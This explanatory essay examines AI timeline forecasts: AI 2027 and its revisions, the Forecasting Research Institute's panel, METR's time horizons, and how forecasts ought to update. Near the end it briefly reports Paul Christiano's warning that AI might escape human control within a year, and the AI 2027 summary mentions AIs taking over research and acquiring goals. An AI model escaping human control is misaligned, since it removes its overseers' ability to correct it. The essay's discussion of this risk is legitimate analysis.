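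Generalists' past mistakes are the stronger reason to believe that they react too little. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored predictions from a 2022 contest after 38 questions had resolved. Participants had underestimated language models on three benchmarks, and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress the most. The contest took place three years before most of Todd's forecasts and used different tests. Superforecasters earned their name by forecasting geopolitics, where it is usually wise to predict little change.

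Company leaders make the opposite mistake, partly because they have products to sell. In early 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He later said this had come true at Anthropic, though not across the industry. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (thezvi, 2026) still judged the prediction clearly wrong. Anthropic has also predicted extremely powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected that prediction to be proved wrong by the middle of the year, and guessed that AI might by then be speeding up research engineering about twofold. If METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace is right, the speedup had probably passed twofold by November 2026.

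### What AI 2027 predicted

In April 2025, members of the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence follows in 2027. Many journalists reported that the group had predicted superintelligence in 2027, then reported in early 2026 that it had backed down. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) disputes both reports.

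The date in the scenario was a mode, the single most likely year. Because such a forecast has a long tail of later dates, the mode usually comes well before the median. For example, a forecaster might give a milestone an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest later. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, and the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is only 28%. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI, by which they meant Top-Expert-Dominating AI, was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Several newspapers compared the old mode with a new median, which made the change look larger than it was. Some also attributed the default date on the group's website to Kokotajlo, though it came from Lifland's settings.

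The scenario's details were even less likely. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland says the group tried to make the broad outline the most likely one but had to invent many specifics. He thought the particular goals the AIs end up with in the story had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

### Longer forecasts, then shorter ones

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model that put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its old model had. The group attributes the shift more to better modelling of how AI speeds up research than to events in the world. Lifland's own forecast moved less than the model's because he had not fully trusted the old version. The old model's date for a milestone slightly harder than the Automated Coder was late 2028, which he had pushed back to 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes.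 His new date for the Automated Coder was mid-2032.

By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was the end of 2030 and Lifland's was the start of 2035. In February, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the group estimated that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as in the scenario.

Its August update raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an event 20 months into the scenario would take about 27 months in reality, and at 60% it would take about 33. Using this calculation, the AI Futures Project estimated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 or early 2028. Kokotajlo liked the method enough to move his date a month earlier.

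The range is wide because the answer depends on which measures are included and how they are combined. The group had dropped some predictions that were already out of date. It had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the scenario began, which made progress on that measure look especially slow. By Todd's figures, revenue was well ahead of the scenario. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

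The political predictions were less accurate. In the story, China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 and devotes enormous resources to them, and the leading American company has security good enough to stop sophisticated criminals. Neither had happened. The group's largest error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen on the survey measure the group chose. The story was roughly right that Chinese models would be about six months behind.

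All this happened before METR's report, which implied that AI was causing a speed-up ahead of the scenario's schedule and moved the group's forecasts into 2027. So the forecasters who paid the most attention to AI moved their dates later through most of 2025 and earlier in 2026. A forecast from a better model isn't necessarily more accurate. The December model fixed real faults in the old one, but Kokotajlo had still given only about a 4% chance to an acceleration like the one METR reported.

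### An expert panel that expects AGI around 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since June 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters surveyed finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, reports a survey conducted between 20 April and 11 May. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms all but the top tenth of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every profession, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date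 was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047 under the same assumption.

News stories that quote "2050" leave out the other 20%. Multiplying through, the median expert's numbers give AGI about a 20% chance by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050, and reach even odds only in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.)

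Part of the gap between this panel's forecasts and the AI Futures Project's comes from the question the panel was asked. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that asking what a panel will conclude gives different answers from asking what will happen. A panellist might be sure that AGI will exist in 2035 but expect colleagues to argue until 2045 about whether it does. The limit on cost also pushes the date later.

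The wording can't explain the panel's forecasts for METR's time horizon, though. The median expert thought AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, while superforecasters chose 2028 and the public 2037. When the survey opened, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, so it had to double 2.4 times to reach eight hours. At METR's slowest doubling time, measured since 2019, that would take about 16 months, until August 2027, if 80% horizons double as quickly as 50% ones. Reaching eight hours only in 2030 would therefore require progress to slow considerably.

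All three groups also expected the 80% horizon to reach only 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Superforecasters were closer to the trend than AI experts were on both questions, the reverse of Todd's general ranking.

The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 somewhat higher than it had in 2025, on a scale where credit cards are level 7, electricity is 8, agriculture is 9 and the rise of humans is 10. Among people who answered both times, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, but hardly changed for the public. The next wave covered harm instead of dates. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100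 billion of damage in a single event by 2050.

### Which answers would change a forecast most

The same institute has a method for identifying in advance which events should change people's forecasts. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 24 people, mostly experts on AI risk, and asked what would change their minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions about whether particular events would happen. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if it happened and if it didn't.

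A question has a high "value of information" if people expect its answer to change their forecasts a lot. In a simplified example, a forecaster gives superintelligence a 25% chance of arriving before 2030 and considers two questions, each about whether an event will happen. The first event has a 50% chance, and would change the forecast to 35% if it happened and 15% if it didn't, an expected shift of 10 points. The second would be far more dramatic but has only a 2% chance. It would change the forecast to 75% if it happened and 24% if it didn't, an expected shift of about 2 points.

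McCaslin and colleagues found that their questions resolving by 2030 were, on average, about nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The best one, about AI causing large-scale deaths to which governments respond badly, provided 6.3% of the information that a perfect question would. A popular question about when machines will match human intelligence provided 0.14%, so these superforecasters would learn almost nothing about the danger from knowing the date. The numbers are shaky, since only eight people made the forecasts and had to judge very unlikely events quickly.

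In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, sceptics said that demonstrations of harmful abilities would change their views, while worried participants cared more about progress in making AI safe.

None of these studies applied the method to the arrival of superintelligence, but it would transfer easily, with one complication. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* warns that a conditional forecast is different from a causal one. If AI companies' revenue triples next year, superintelligence before 2030 becomes more likely, partly because the companies can buy more chips and partly because the higher revenue is evidence that their models have become more capable. A conditional forecast combines the effect of the money with that evidence. This suits someone reading the news, but it would mislead a government that wanted to know what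 taxing the revenue would do.

The method's main drawback was its cost, which AI may remove. Specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, though about a year ago they were still noticeably worse on conditional ones.

### Why forecasts shouldn't drift

A forecaster who expects to be more confident next year should be more confident today. For any fixed event, such as superintelligence before 2030, today's forecast must equal the average of the forecasts that might follow a year of news.

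This rule limits how often big revisions should happen. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 10% chance. Ten should occur. If the forecaster later raised 30 of them to 50% or more, at least 15 should occur, which is more than the original forecasts allow. At most 20 can reach 50%, so a rise from 10% to 50% should happen no more than one time in five.

Lifland has twice gone from giving an outcome roughly a 10% chance to thinking it likely. In 2021 he gave transformative AI a little over a 10% chance by 2036, and by April 2025 his median for AGI was 2031. In December 2025 he gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance by mid-2027, so he can't have given the more advanced Superhuman AI Researcher much more than that by the end of 2027. In November 2026 he thought the Superhuman AI Researcher was likely by then. Two such moves in a row should happen about one time in 25.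 But these were his two largest moves, picked out afterwards, and between them he moved his forecast about four years later.

Medians are more complicated than probabilities because the passage of time alone can move them later. If a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived, the median is always about 6.6 years away, so each year without the milestone moves the median date one year later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 in December 2022 and the end of 2030 in January 2026, which is about five years away both times. That shift is close to what one would expect from a forecaster who had learned nothing new, though journalists treated it as a retreat.

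Medians that keep moving earlier, then, go against the normal direction. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* estimates that expert medians for AGI went from roughly 2060 to roughly 2033 in six years. The definitions vary too much to trust the exact size of the shift, and the estimates depend heavily on which experts one asks, as the panel's 2050 shows. Still, a group whose forecasts shorten year after year has probably been reacting too little each time. If every revision tends to be followed by another half as large, the forecaster should double the first one, since 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 2.

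That correction fits the panel's generalists much better than Kokotajlo and Lifland, whose forecasts have changed direction several times. It should also stop once forecasters have noticed the pattern and corrected for it themselves, because their timelines are then no more likely to shorten than to lengthen.

New evidence should make a forecaster more certain on average, but not always. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explains that uncertainty may grow if timelines start to look longer, because the remaining probability spreads over many more years.

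### Copying and vivid news

Forecasters might also shorten their timelines together because they listen to one another. Lifland thinks his median fell from 2038 to 2035 in 2024 at least partly because he spent time around people with shorter timelines. Three years earlier, he had assumed that people who work on AI safety lean towards short timelines, so he had discounted their views. Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 in early 2025 because an argument by Lifland and a colleague convinced him.

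Deferring to a well-informed friend is sensible, and it has often made Kokotajlo's dates later. But an outsider who counts how many forecasters agree can overestimate the evidence. If five forecasters move their dates earlier after reading the same report and talking to each other, their agreement adds to the evidence from that report only to the extent that each of them checked it separately.

Zvi Mowshowitz again complains that people should have updated their views months before METR's November report. He also worries that some then overreacted and began to treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the default. It is easier to react to one report with a striking number than to a year of small hints, even if the hints contained most of the information.

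Generalist forecasters and the public have repeatedly reacted too little to progress in mathematics and programming. The small group of specialists who follow every release have revised their forecasts in both directions, and in November they may have gone too far. Readers whose forecasts still resemble the panel's should probably move them years earlier, but those who already followed the specialists in November don't have the same reason to go further.

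### November 2026

The most alarming forecast came from Paul Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher, who told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the chance of superintelligence within a year was about a third if companies don't slow down. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) reports that his view had shifted because of AI's results in mathematics and computer science research over the previous two months and METR's finding about Anthropic. Christiano said that the most obvious mistake in his past forecasts was expecting slower progress, and that this was already clear a year earlier.

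Patel expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* (2026). That is close to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, so it is an easier target than Christiano's. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a bit less than 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

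These forecasts are closer together than they seem. The AI Futures Project gives Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance before 2028, and superintelligence comes later, so Christiano's one in three is consistent with that estimate. All of these forecasts differ more from the panel's, whose median expert gave AGI about a 20% chance by 2039. The panel answered half a year before METR's report, and some of its members will have changed their estimates since.

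In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also from November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They disagree with the alarmed group mostly about how fast AI's effects will arrive. They think that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will set the pace. A hospital with a brilliant diagnostic model, for example, still has to retrain its staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and persuade doctors to trust it. Their argument is compatible with Christiano's date.

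They disagree with Christiano about the date in one respect. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that superintelligence follows, and they see a widening gap between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. If that gap keeps widening, the benchmarks and mathematical results that influenced him are a poor guide to superintelligence. The rise in the Remote Labor Index is some evidence against a widening gap, because people judge the work in that index.

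Patel once remarked that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. His claim is about the consequences of AI, so flat employment figures would support it but would be very weak evidence about when superintelligence will arrive. Revenue has so far counted against his claim, because it has exceeded even enthusiasts' forecasts.

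Christiano's warning that AI might escape human control is also about consequences. He puts the risk over the next year well above 10% if developers proceed at full speed. One could dispute his date, or whether a superintelligence built so quickly would be hard to control. Slowing down would help with the danger he describes even if his date is a few years too early.

An uneventful 2027 would be only modest evidence against forecasts that superintelligence could arrive soon. In *AI #194*, thezvi expects critics to call the forecasters discredited if the world looks normal in a year, but points out that half of all events should come after a well-calibrated median. Christiano gave superintelligence a one-in-three chance of arriving within the year. A sceptic who gave it a 5% chance would have assigned an uneventful year about 1.4 times the probability that Christiano did (95% against 67%),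 so someone who trusted the two equally beforehand should afterwards favour the sceptic by about 59 to 41.
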